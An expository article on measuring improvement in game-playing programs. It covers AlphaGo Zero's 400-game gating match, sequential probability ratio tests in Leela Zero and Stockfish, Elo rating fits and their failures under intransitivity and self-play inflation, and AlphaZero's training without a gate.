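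## What a score of 55% over 400 games proves

Silver and colleagues do not report how often their gating match would promote a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, or reject one that is better. Both error rates follow from the match rules if the 400 games are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others.

Two equally strong players would each win 200 games on average. The standard deviation, or the typical distance from that average, is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10 games. A candidate needs at least 221 wins, about two standard deviations above average, and an equal player would reach that in about 2% of matches. The same calculation works for other true win rates, meaning the share of games a candidate would win over an endless match.

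| True win rate | Average wins in 400 games | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 190 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 200 | 2% |
| 52.5% | 210 | 15% |
| 55% | 220 | 48% |
| 57.5% | 230 | 83% |
| 60% | 240 | 98% |

A candidate with a true win rate of exactly 55% fails slightly more often than it passes, because passing requires more than 220 wins and it averages 220. A candidate needs a true win rate of around 60% to be almost certain of passing.

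A narrow pass is fairly good evidence that the candidate is stronger, but weak evidence of how much stronger. With 221 wins in 400 games, the 95% confidence interval for the candidate's true win rate runs from about 50.4% to 60.1%.

The reliability of a pass also depends on how many candidates are really better. Suppose that 50 out of 100 candidates have a true win rate of 55% against the incumbent and the rest only equal it. About 24 of the better candidates and one of the others will pass, so nearly every promotion is a real improvement. If only 10 of the 100 are better, about five of them and two of the others will pass, so more than a quarter of the promoted candidates are no stronger than the incumbent. The second case presumably resembles the later stages of training, when improvements are harder to find.

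### Missed improvements

A lower threshold would accept more small improvements. If the gate required more than 52.5%, a candidate with that true win rate would pass 48% of the time instead of 15%. But an equal player would pass 15% of the time instead of 2%.

Only more games can reduce both errors, and the number needed grows quickly. Random variation in the score shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so detecting an advantage a quarter as large takes 16 times as many. In a match of 6,400 games with a threshold of 51.25%, a challenger equal to the current player would pass 2% of the time, and one with an expected score of 52.5% would pass 98% of the time. Testing all 700 checkpoints of the three-day run this way would take about 4.5 million games, nearly as many as the run's 4.9 million games of self-play.

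AlphaGo Zero's gate often misses small improvements, but this does little harm because the optimiser keeps training from a candidate's parameters after it fails. If four candidates in a row each have a true win rate of 52.5%, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them passes, and further training may produce a stronger one. Promoting an equal player by mistake also does little harm, since its training games are about as good as the incumbent's. A weaker player would do more harm by producing worse training games, but one with a true win rate of 47.5% passes only about once in 900 matches.

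In a hand-written chess program, a useless change that passes by luck stays in the code and makes it more complicated, which is a reason to guard more strictly against accepting bad changes than against rejecting good ones. In *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?*, Zenmastur suggested that when only about one change in ten is accepted, letting through 1% of bad changes and rejecting 4% of good ones might be more efficient than allowing equal error rates. Another forum user, Laskos, found a similar imbalance to be best and estimated that it could save the Stockfish project 20% of its testing work.

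### Seven hundred tries

An error rate of 2% is small for one match, but the errors add up over a training run. If all 700 checkpoints had been exactly as strong as the incumbent, about 14 would have passed by luck. Each would have won at least 55.25% of its games, which corresponds to a gain of over 35 Elo points. Adding up the 14 gains would give more than 500 points of apparent progress, even though the program had not improved.

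Michel Van den Bergh, who has written statistical software for testing chess programs, gave the Leela Chess Zero project a similar warning in April 2018. Linscott's *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018) had announced a looser threshold. In the discussion that followed, one participant proposed accepting every network with a positive result, which he thought would guarantee improvement. Van den Bergh asked him to imagine that all the networks were equally strong. Half the tests would still show a gain, and by accepting only the winners the project would seem to improve steadily without getting any stronger.

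He added that the best threshold depends on how often candidates are really better or worse, and by how much. Nobody knows this accurately, and it is likely to change quickly during training. Traditionally, the threshold is strict, which he thought works extremely well for Stockfish. He was less sure about neural networks, where a setback may turn into an improvement after more training.

The same selection effect exaggerates real improvements. A candidate with a true win rate of 52.5% leads by about 17 Elo points, but it passes only if its match result suggests a lead of 36 or more. Its next match will probably show a smaller lead, even if the candidate is just as strong.

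Leela Zero's networks show this pattern. In *LZ's progression*, a Go forum thread, Vargo matched network 212 against network 202. If each of the ten steps between them had been a true 55% win rate and the advantages had multiplied, the newer network should have won about 88% of the games. It won 32 of 50, or 64%, which is below 88% even with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. In a later 400-game test reported in the same thread, network 240 beat network 230 by 233 to 167, or 58%. A user who followed the project's own tests wrote in June 2019 that the true gain since network 174 was about 5 Elo points per network, a seventh of what a 55% win rate implies.

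Other users replied to Vargo that advantages need not multiply, because Go requires several skills and a player may be better at one and worse at another. This could explain part of the shortfall. The user moha thought accumulated luck was the larger effect and expected most of the 55% results to fall if someone repeated the matches. This is plausible because a candidate with a true gain of 5 Elo points would pass a 400-game gate about 4% of the time.

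moha also thought that a score of 55% over 400 games was hard to reach by luck alone in a few dozen tries. That is too optimistic. After 35 tries, the chance that at least one equal player has passed is already slightly above 50%.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Playing all 400 games is wasteful when the result is clear much earlier, but stopping the first time the score looks good makes it easier for a player to pass by luck. After 100 games, an equal player has a score above 55% about 14% of the time, and every further check gives it another chance to pass.

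The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, solves this problem. It compares two hypotheses about the candidate, for example that its true win rate is 50% (H0) or 55% (H1). After each game, it updates the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), a running total that rises when a result is more likely under H1 and falls when it is more likely under H0:

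- a win adds ln(0.55 / 0.50) = 0.095
- a loss adds ln(0.45 / 0.50) = −0.105

The match continues until the total reaches an upper limit, where the candidate passes, or a lower limit, where it fails. If α is the acceptable chance of passing a candidate when H0 is true, and β the acceptable chance of failing one when H1 is true, the limits are

upper = ln((1 − β) / α)  lower = ln(β / (1 − α))

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. A candidate that won every game would pass after 31.

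The length of the match depends on the candidate's strength. With these hypotheses, a 60% player would pass after about 200 games on average, and a 40% player would fail after about 120. A player at exactly 50% or 55% would need about 530. Matches are longest, averaging around 860 games, when the player is halfway between the two hypotheses and either verdict is about equally likely. A match of fixed length would need about 1,080 games for the same error rates. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* points out that testers don't have to choose the number of games in advance.

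Leela Zero's version of the test, in Calignano and Pihlajisto's *SPRT.cpp* (2017), came from a program for running chess matches. Its formula needs at least one draw to work, but Go with half-point compensation has no draws, so Calignano's *Validation.cpp* (2017), the tool that runs the matches, enters one imaginary draw at the start. The tool sets both error rates to 5% and swaps the players' colours after every game. When the test accepts H0, the tool reports that the first network is "worse", although H0 may only mean that the two are equal.

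The choice of hypotheses matters as much as the error rates. In one match reported in *LZ's progression*, a network trained on data from the Minigo project beat a Leela Zero network by 222 games to 178, which would have passed AlphaGo Zero's gate. But the user had set the tool to distinguish a rating difference of 0 points from a difference of 1, and after 400 games the LLR had moved only 0.13 from zero. If either hypothesis were exactly true, the test would need more than 600,000 games on average to reach a decision.

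In August 2019, Leela Zero's public match list contained two entries for the same pair of networks, with the same time stamp:

| Wins for candidate | Wins for incumbent | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 318 | 55.08% | Pass |
| 498 | 425 | 53.95% | Fail |

A user in the thread attributed this to a server error that had since been fixed. The entries may be two stages of one running count, in which case the last 215 games split 108 to 107 and brought the score back below 55%. If they were separate matches, chance could easily explain the difference of about one percentage point between them.

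In either case, the failing score is evidence that the candidate was better. An equal player would win 498 or more of 923 games less than 1% of the time, but would win 221 or more of 400 about 2% of the time. The failing score is therefore stronger evidence of improvement than the lowest score that passes AlphaGo Zero's gate. The candidate failed because the rule required an observed score above 55%, and a better player can score less than that.

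### How Stockfish tests a change

Stockfish's developers look for much smaller improvements than AlphaGo Zero's gate could detect. Volunteers lend their computers to a testing system called Fishtest, which plays each modified version against the current one. According to Stockfish's documentation, measuring such small differences accurately typically takes tens of thousands of games.

Stockfish's contributor guide, *Creating my first test*, describes two stages of testing. A change must pass an SPRT in fast games, where each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then another in slower games, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Contributors should not stop a standard test early unless they find a critical mistake near its start. A change that passes both stages still needs a review by the maintainers.

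Test records from 2026 give the hypotheses in current use:

| Test | H0 | H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, fast games | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Improvement, slower games | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification, both stages | −1.75 | 0.25 |

The units are *normalised Elo*. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* recommends them because the expected length of a test then depends only on the two hypotheses, not on the proportion of draws. The LLR limits are again ±2.94.

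A change to Stockfish's search in February 2026 is a typical example. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records that it passed the first stage after 89,472 games, with 396 more wins than losses, and the second after 95,880 games, with 439 more. Its score was about 50.2% in both. *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) shows that a change in August, which only helped the program fetch data from memory sooner, needed 480,448 fast games to pass, with a score of about 50.1%.

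The two stages together are very strict. If a change is worth the same at both speeds, its approximate chances of passing are:

| True gain (normalised Elo) | Fast games | Slower games | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 98% |

If 10,000 worthless changes went through this process in a year, about six would pass, compared with about 200 under AlphaGo Zero's gate. But the stricter process also rejects most changes worth one point.

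Repeated attempts would weaken this protection. If a programmer submits five worthless variants of an idea, the chance that at least one passes the first stage is 23%. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* therefore suggests a limit of four or five tries per idea. It also warns that estimated gains are biased upwards unless failed changes are included. To measure overall progress, the project plays separate matches against a fixed earlier release, and these usually show a smaller gain than the sum of the individual estimates. Using separate matches avoids one of the problems Van den Bergh raised about Leela Chess Zero's progress graph, which used the same matches to choose networks and to measure their improvement.

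Simplifications, which remove code, are tested to a different standard. The hypotheses are chosen mainly to reject a loss of strength, so a change with no effect passes each stage about 90% of the time. *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) explains that the project reversed a change in May 2026 because it had been tested only as a simplification when it should have had to show a gain. The change had not passed even that easier test in fast games.

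A match result also applies only to the conditions of the match. *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) describes a change that failed a test of 108,320 fast games, with slightly more losses than wins. It then passed in slower games with a score of 50.4%, and in still slower ones with 50.6%. A gate that used only fast games would have rejected it. AlphaGo Zero's gate tested every candidate at 0.4 seconds per move, so it could have missed improvements that appear only with more thinking time.

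### Games that are not independent

All the error rates above assume independent games, and repetition makes a lucky pass more likely. If a 400-game match consisted of 100 different games, each played four times, an equal player would pass by winning more than 55 of the 100, which happens about 14% of the time instead of 2%. Repeating only the openings has a similar effect. Suppose the match uses 20 openings for 20 games each, and the results of any two games with the same opening have a correlation of 0.1 because one player handles that opening better. The 400 games then provide only as much evidence as about 138 independent games, and an equal player passes about 11% of the time.

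moha raised this problem for Leela Zero, where the first moves and the corner sequences were often identical. Checking for duplicate games does not rule it out, since two games can share an opening and differ later. Vargo played the same two networks against each other in several 400-game matches and was surprised when one of them won 33% of the games in the first match and 39% in the second, with no duplicate games in either. But independent matches would differ by that much about 8% of the time, so this pair of results is only weak evidence of a problem.

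Van den Bergh considered repeated openings the more serious flaw in Leela Chess Zero's graph. Each match used only a few openings, so it measured improvement in those openings, and the networks' preferred openings changed over time. The graph therefore added up gains measured under different conditions. At one point it put network 83 ahead of network 92 by 130 points, although network 92 had won their direct match by a margin worth 20 points. Van den Bergh accepted that a gate could let the networks choose their own openings if the aim was to learn without human knowledge, but thought that measuring progress required a prepared set of openings.

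Fishtest uses such a set, called an opening book, and scores games in pairs. A position that favours White tends to give each player one win when they swap colours, so treating the two games as independent would overstate the luck in the match. In the fast games of the February 2026 test, the variance of a pair's score was 0.13, compared with 0.26 for independent games with the same proportions of wins, draws and losses. Scoring games in pairs therefore roughly halves the number of games needed to detect a given difference.

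The opening book also biases the test, because changes that happen to suit its openings are more likely to pass. Stockfish's developers have seen this several times, and a change that passed with one book may gain less with another.

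## Elo ratings: putting many players on one scale

A gating match compares two players, but a training run produces hundreds. The 700 checkpoints of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run form about 245,000 pairs, too many to play 400 games for each pair. A rating system estimates the results of unplayed matches from those that were played. The best-known system is named after Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess around 1960. Each player gets one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. Programmers now use the same formula for Go programs, video games and chatbots, which they rate from people's votes.

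### From ratings to scores and back

If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw half. Solving for the difference gives the gap that corresponds to a known score:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
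| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The fraction E / (1 − E) is A's odds of winning, and every additional 400 points of rating lead multiplies those odds by ten. A score of 55% gives odds of 11 to 9, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish, mostly from draws, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. A record of 64 wins and 36 losses would give the same lead.

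Elo predictions depend only on the differences between players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so a rating of 3,000 has no meaning until someone assigns one player a fixed rating, such as zero.

For players whose strength changes, the system corrects the ratings after every game:

R′ = R + K(S − E)

S is the actual result, E the expected one, and K the most points a single game can move. If a player with 1,700 points meets one with 1,500 and K is 20, the favourite takes about 5 points from its opponent by winning and gives up about 15 by losing. If the favourite's true win rate is 76%, these gains and losses cancel out on average and the gap stays near 200. If the rate is higher, the gap grows until the prediction matches the results. A large K lets a rating follow a player's progress quickly, but also lets a few lucky games move it a long way.

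### Fitting a whole table of results

Updating ratings after every game makes them depend on the order of the games. A saved network does not change, so its oldest game is as informative as its latest, and it makes more sense to fit all the ratings at once. The fitted ratings are those that make the recorded results most probable. With these ratings, each player's total score equals the total predicted for it over the same games. The predictions for single matches can still be wrong, but each player's errors add up to zero.

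Such a fit nearly always exists, even if the formula describes the players badly. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that there is exactly one set of final ratings, apart from shifts of the whole scale, if the matches connect all the players directly or through others. Finding ratings for a group of players is therefore no evidence that one number per player is enough to describe them.

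Silver and colleagues used a program called BayesElo to fit the results of a tournament among the AlphaGo programs, at five seconds per move. A plain fit has trouble with a player that wins every game, because the results become more probable the higher its rating goes, without limit. A Bayesian fit avoids this by starting from a mild assumption about how far apart the players are likely to be. These were the ratings:

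| Player | Rating | Predicted score against the player below |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | 87% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 63% |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | |

The paper's Elo formula contains a slip: it uses the exponential function where the usual formula uses a power of ten. With the constant given, a gap of 200 points would mean a 62% chance of winning, but elsewhere the paper equates 200 points with 75%, which fits only the usual formula.

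A separate 100-game match provides a check on the top of the table. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 87%, and it scored 89%. The agreement is good, especially since the players had two hours each in the match, compared with five seconds per move in the games used for the ratings. The match result is compatible with any true win rate between about 81% and 94%.

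The larger gaps are much harder to check. According to the ratings, AlphaGo Zero should lose to AlphaGo Lee about once in 4,100 games. A 100-game match can hardly test that, since a score of 100–0 is compatible with any gap above about 600 points. Estimates of such large gaps depend on games involving players rated in between, and on the assumption that the smaller gaps can be added together.

### When the gaps do not add up

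The Elo formula assumes that the stronger player wins more often, and it also fixes the expected score between two players once their expected scores against a third are known. If A scores 55% against B and B scores 55% against C, multiplying the odds gives 121 to 81, so A should score about 60% against C. The rules of Go and chess don't guarantee this.

The counterexample in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) has three players. A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. The players are transitive, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. But the Elo gaps of 35 points between A and B and 14 points between B and C together predict that A will score only 57% against C. A's actual score of 90% corresponds to a gap of 382 points.

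If each pair plays 100 games and the results match these win rates exactly, the best fit puts A 122 points above B and B 99 points above C:

| Match | Wins for the first player | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 | 67 |
| B against C | 52 | 64 |
| A against C | 90 | 78 |

A won 145 games in total, which matches the fitted prediction of 67 + 78 = 145, and the totals for B and C match too. But the prediction for each of the three pairings is off by 12 games. Playing more games would not fix these errors, because they come from the formula.

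The ratings also depend on who plays whom. If A and C never meet, the fit uses only the two small gaps and predicts 57% for A against C. If A plays both of the others but they never play each other, B is rated 347 points above C, even though B barely beats C. Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever the true gaps do not add up, at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses cases like these, in which a single path of matches connects each player to the others, so a player's rating is the sum of the gaps along the path. The accepted players of a gating series form such a path, since each has to beat only its predecessor.

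Near-identical players have a similar effect. With ten copies of B in the tournament, Lanctot and colleagues found that Elo predicts a score of 63.1% for A against C, compared with 78% when there is only one B. Most of the games now involve a copy of B, so the fit reproduces those results well but loses accuracy on the match between A and C. Self-play training runs produce long series of very similar checkpoints, so a tournament among them mostly measures how well a player does against one family of opponents.

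The errors can even put players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a player who narrowly beats two others, one of whom easily beats the other. Suppose the first player wins 55% of its games against each opponent, and the second wins 95% against the third. If each pair plays the same number of games, the second player wins more games overall, so Elo places it about 77 points above the first. Elo then predicts that the second player will score 61% against the first, when it actually scores 45%. A direct match, like AlphaGo Zero's gate, would rank these two correctly.

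To see how often this happens in practice, Bertrand and colleagues gave each player two numbers instead of one, for strength and for consistency, meaning how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Their formula multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistency before turning it into a win rate, so the same difference in strength can mean a narrow advantage for one pair and a large one for another.

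They applied the method to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model put the players in a consistent order from strongest to weakest, with no cycles. StarCraft was mostly transitive too, but less clearly. They also took tables of results from many other games, most with computer players, and hid a fifth of the entries. Their method usually predicted the hidden entries better than Elo did, which supports their claim that real games can be transitive without being additive. However, the improvement was greatest in games researchers consider cyclic, such as simplified poker, so games with a clear order of players don't account for all of it.

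### Why self-play ratings climb too high

Adding rating gaps can also underestimate the difference between two players, as in a number game that a user called dfan described in the Leela Zero thread Vargo started. Alice picks a random number from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200, and the higher number wins. Bob beats Alice about seven times in eight, and Carol beats Bob equally often. Multiplying the odds gives Carol a 98% chance of beating Alice, but Carol always wins. The true gap is also larger than the sum in the example of Lanctot and colleagues.

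In self-play, errors from adding up Elo gaps mostly overstate the improvement, as with Leela Zero's networks 202 and 212. In an earlier series, between 22 April and 14 May 2018, eleven networks in a row beat their predecessors with between 54% and 59% of the games. By Vargo's calculation, the last one should have won 93% of its games against the network before the series, a lead of about 456 points. In a direct match of 100 games, it won 78, which corresponds to a lead of 220 points. Even allowing for luck, its true win rate was probably no higher than about 86%, so the sum of the gaps was far too large.

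A network's advantage over its predecessor can shrink against other opponents even when it is real and not just accumulated luck from narrowly passed gating matches. Two successive networks play in nearly the same style and share most of their weaknesses, so a small improvement in one can decide many games between them. The forum user jokkebk suggested that a minuscule advantage might produce an 80% win rate between players with the same style. The same improvement may seldom matter against an opponent that plays differently.

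Bill Spight, another user, compared the effect to regression to the mean, the tendency of very tall fathers to have sons who are tall but less so. A candidate that has just beaten the incumbent is likely to be good at the skills that counted in that match. An older network has different weaknesses, so the candidate loses part of its advantage against it. The candidate may even have lost skills that the incumbent never tested. In the extreme case, the players form a cycle, and the ratings keep rising although the players are not getting stronger overall.

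An opponent from outside the project made the inflation easy to see. Leela Zero's developers regularly tested their networks against ELF v0, a Go network released by Facebook, and calculated ELF's rating from each match. For example, if ELF won 85% of its games against a network rated 11,300, it was about 300 points stronger and got a rating of 11,600. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* (2018), a user pointed out that ELF appeared twice on the graph, with ratings 882 points apart. According to the Elo formula, that meant ELF should win 99.4% of its games against itself. ELF had not changed, so the difference came from the ratings of the Leela Zero networks it had played.

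An earlier comparison gave similar evidence. Network 136 was rated about 150 points above network 132 on Leela Zero's own scale. ELF had won 93% of its games against network 132, so if the gain were real, ELF should have won only about 85% against network 136. Instead it won 94%. jokkebk, who noticed this, thought luck or a change in the match settings might be partly responsible, but the result is hard to reconcile with a gain of 150 points.

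By the time of *How strong is leela zero actually?*, a discussion on an online Go server's forum, Leela Zero's website rated it at about 15,000 points, while AlphaGo Zero had finished at about 5,000. Taken literally, that 10,000-point gap means odds of 10²⁵ to 1 in Leela Zero's favour. One reply put Leela Zero's real strength at about the level of AlphaGo Master, which would make it slightly weaker than AlphaGo Zero. Some of the difference may come from the projects setting different zero points, but no choice of zero could account for ELF's 882 points.

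The graph for Leela Chess Zero climbed in the same way. In the discussion Linscott started, a user noted on 1 April 2018 that network 73 had reached 4,340 points, about 1,500 more than the best human players. A few hours later, another user mentioned an engine that was only reaching 2,000. Van den Bergh's objection to using the same matches to choose and measure networks applies to any rating built up from a series of gating matches.

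### Outside opponents and fixed points

Silver and colleagues tied their Elo scale to players outside the training run. They fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older Go programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo, at their values from an earlier tournament. They also included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to connect the scale to human players. They write that AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". For the training curves, they added games against baseline players whose ratings were already known.

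Using several fixed players matters because inflation stretches a scale as well as shifting it. With a single fixed player at the bottom, every exaggerated gap above it adds to the ratings at the top. Fixed players spread over the whole range limit how far these errors can build up. AlphaGo Zero's scale has no fixed player near the top. The nearest, AlphaGo Fan, is some 2,000 points below the strongest program. The scale is also only weakly tied to human players, because AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from under 30% to over 99%.

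Projects without a collection of outside programs can use their own older versions as a panel of opponents. Spight suggested that a new Leela Zero network should ideally play all the previous winners, but thought the last three or four would probably do. These matches would detect a network that had learned only to beat its immediate predecessor, but not a weakness shared by the whole series, since none of the opponents could exploit it.

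Most chess programs have outside ratings, because hobbyists run large tournaments and publish the results. *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, by the hobbyist AlwaysHasIt, estimated where each Leela network would stand among these ratings, in order to find changes that self-play ratings did not reveal. But these figures also depend on the choice of opponents. In one comparison from *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Leela's measured strength against conventional programs differed by 185 points between two cases, with a margin of error of 69. The user who made the comparison concluded that a rating for Leela against such programs gives little more than an order of magnitude, and only when the conditions are given with it.

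One also cannot compare ratings from lists that share no games. In *Real engine ELO* (2026), another TalkChess thread, users discussed why chess programs have different ratings on the lists for fast and slow games. John Kominek replied that neither list is wrong, because they are separate pools of players and each describes the relative strength of its own members. He thought that fast games make the differences between programs larger.

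Perfect play is the firmest reference point for a rating scale, and it is available in small enough games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect its own two sides. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 checkpoints during training. Every checkpoint played 1,024 games against every other one on the same board size, half with each colour. Jones then matched the best checkpoints against MoHex and shifted the scale so that perfect play had a rating of zero.

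A rating on this scale measures a player's distance from perfect play. A player at −50 should score about 43% against MoHex when the two take turns moving first, and a rating far above zero would suggest an error in the ratings. The best networks came out level with MoHex on every board. Unlike self-play ratings, the scale also allows comparisons between board sizes. For example, the distance from random to perfect play grows by about 500 points with each extra cell of board width. Jones points out that even this scale assumes transitivity, and perfect play fixes only its upper end. The scale also can't be used for full-sized Go or chess, where nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

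### The Generals.io agent

A case from 2026 shows how much a rating can depend on the method, even with plenty of data and many outside opponents. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players build armies on a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained only against itself and built to reach the top of the game's public ranking. One fixed version played on the public server from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten of the site's weekly tables.

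The site does not publish everything that goes into its ratings, so Straka and colleagues collected all 173,776 ranked games of those two months, among 14,616 players, and calculated their own ratings. They started every player at 1,500 points and went through the games in order with three values of K. To measure the uncertainty, they drew days at random from the 62, with replacement, and recalculated all the ratings from those days' games. They did this 20,000 times and counted how often at least one other player's rating equalled or exceeded the agent's.

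| K | Agent's rating | Lead over the next player | Chance that another player is at least level | Same, among players with 100 or more games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,003 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2,128 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 2,305 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The same games gave the agent ratings from 2,003 to 2,305. Its lead hardly changed, but the confidence in that lead varied greatly. With a K-factor of 40, a rating reflects only about the last ten games, and among thousands of players a few will always be on a lucky streak.

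The agent also came first under three settings of OpenSkill, a newer system that describes each player's skill by an estimate and a margin of uncertainty. The chance that the agent was stronger than all 571 players with at least 100 games was between 97.7% and 99.3%, assuming that the uncertainty about a player does not grow while the player is away. When Straka and colleagues let the uncertainty grow, the agent stayed in first place, but the chance fell to between 65% and 72%.

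The agent's direct results are easier to interpret. It won 189 of 256 games (74%) against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and 32 of 50 (64%) against shimatetsu, who reached the same peak rating during those two months. A lead of 154 points predicts a 71% win rate, so the ratings and the matches roughly agree for the opponents that matter most. Neither player was involved in the agent's training, so these results are much better evidence of its strength than wins over its own earlier versions.

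## How AlphaZero improved without a gate

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced less than two months after AlphaGo Zero, has no gating match. It keeps one network, which the optimiser updates continually, and the self-play workers always use the latest parameters. If an update makes the network weaker, the weaker network still generates the next training games. Silver and colleagues describe the change in a few sentences and do not explain why they dropped the test.

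DeepMind still played saved versions of AlphaZero against each other and against an established program, at one second per move, to draw its rating curve. These games measured progress but did not affect training.

### The quantity that training reduces

AlphaZero's training reduces the same quantity as AlphaGo Zero's, called the loss, with the search's move probabilities π and the game's result z as targets:

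l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the network's forecast. If the network forecasts v = 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the game is drawn, z is 0 and the error is 0.04. Similar positions can lead to different results, and the forecast with the lowest average error is the mean of those results. If ten games pass through similar positions and end in six wins, three draws and a loss, the best forecast is 0.5. AlphaGo Zero could treat v as a measure of the chance of winning because its games had no draws. Chess and shogi games can be drawn, so AlphaZero has to forecast the expected result.

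The second term compares the network's move probabilities with the search's. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search spends 25%, 70% and 5% of its visits on them. The term is then 1.09 (using natural logarithms). It would fall to 0.75, its minimum for this position, if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training therefore moves probability from the first move to the second.

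The third term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise quirks of the stored games.

None of the terms in the loss compares the new network with an older one. Lowering the loss makes the network better at imitating the search and predicting results. This produces a stronger player only if the search's moves are better than the network's own.

### Why the next network is usually stronger

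The search's move probabilities are usually better than the network's own, because the search looks ahead. Suppose the network gives a probability of 10% to a move that wins by force a few turns later. The search tries the move occasionally, reaches positions where the win is obvious, and then tries it more often, until the move has most of the visits. Training then raises the network's probability for the move, and the next search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

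The search can also improve on the network without reaching the end of a game. Silver and colleagues point out that the search averages the network's evaluations over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel out. AlphaGo Zero's strongest network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without a search, which gives an idea of how much one can add.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how AlphaZero's training data improves. Because the latest network plays with a search, its games are slightly better than those already stored. The new games replace the oldest ones, so the network always learns from somewhat better play than before.

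In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, West, Maire and colleagues (2019) consider the first move of the first game. The search does not reach the end of the game from there, so its choice of move depends only on the random network. Later in the same game, the search reaches finished positions, which the rules score correctly. The network can learn to evaluate positions near the end first, and the search can then use those evaluations to assess slightly earlier positions.

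West and colleagues tested this idea by leaving the early part of each game out of the data at the beginning of training. Their program learned faster at first than one trained on whole games. Part of the gain came from the time saved by playing the unused moves at random, but the program was also ahead after the same number of training steps.

The same process can repair a bad update. If an update makes the network overrate a certain attack, it will play that attack in its next games and lose if the defending side finds the refutation. Training on those losses lowers the network's forecasts for such positions. With a gate, the faulty network would probably fail its match, and the training games would still come from an incumbent that seldom plays the attack, so the network in training would get less data about its mistake. But because the same network plays both sides, the defender may also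 miss the refutation, and a shared blind spot can survive, as one later did in KataGo.

The store of older games also limits the damage from a weaker network, as in AlphaGo Zero. In the 2017 Go run, AlphaZero produced about 30,000 games for every 1,000 training steps, which would be 6% of a store the size of AlphaGo Zero's, which held 500,000 games.

### The match results

AlphaZero played two other matches under the same conditions as its 2017 match against Stockfish, in which it had 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat Elmo, the world champion shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

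A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported longer matches, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 57%, a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, so its success did not depend on a single opponent or on the openings the programs chose. It won 91% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

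Silver and colleagues report that separate training runs reached similar strength. This suggests that training was stable without a gate, because a method that often collapsed after a bad update would have given less consistent results.

The matches show that a program can reach this level without a gate. The Go result might also suggest that training works better without one, but AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero differed in many other ways:

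| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | AlphaZero, 2017 Go run |
|---|---|---|
| Gating match | 400 games | None |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Random choice of moves in self-play | First 30 moves | Whole game |
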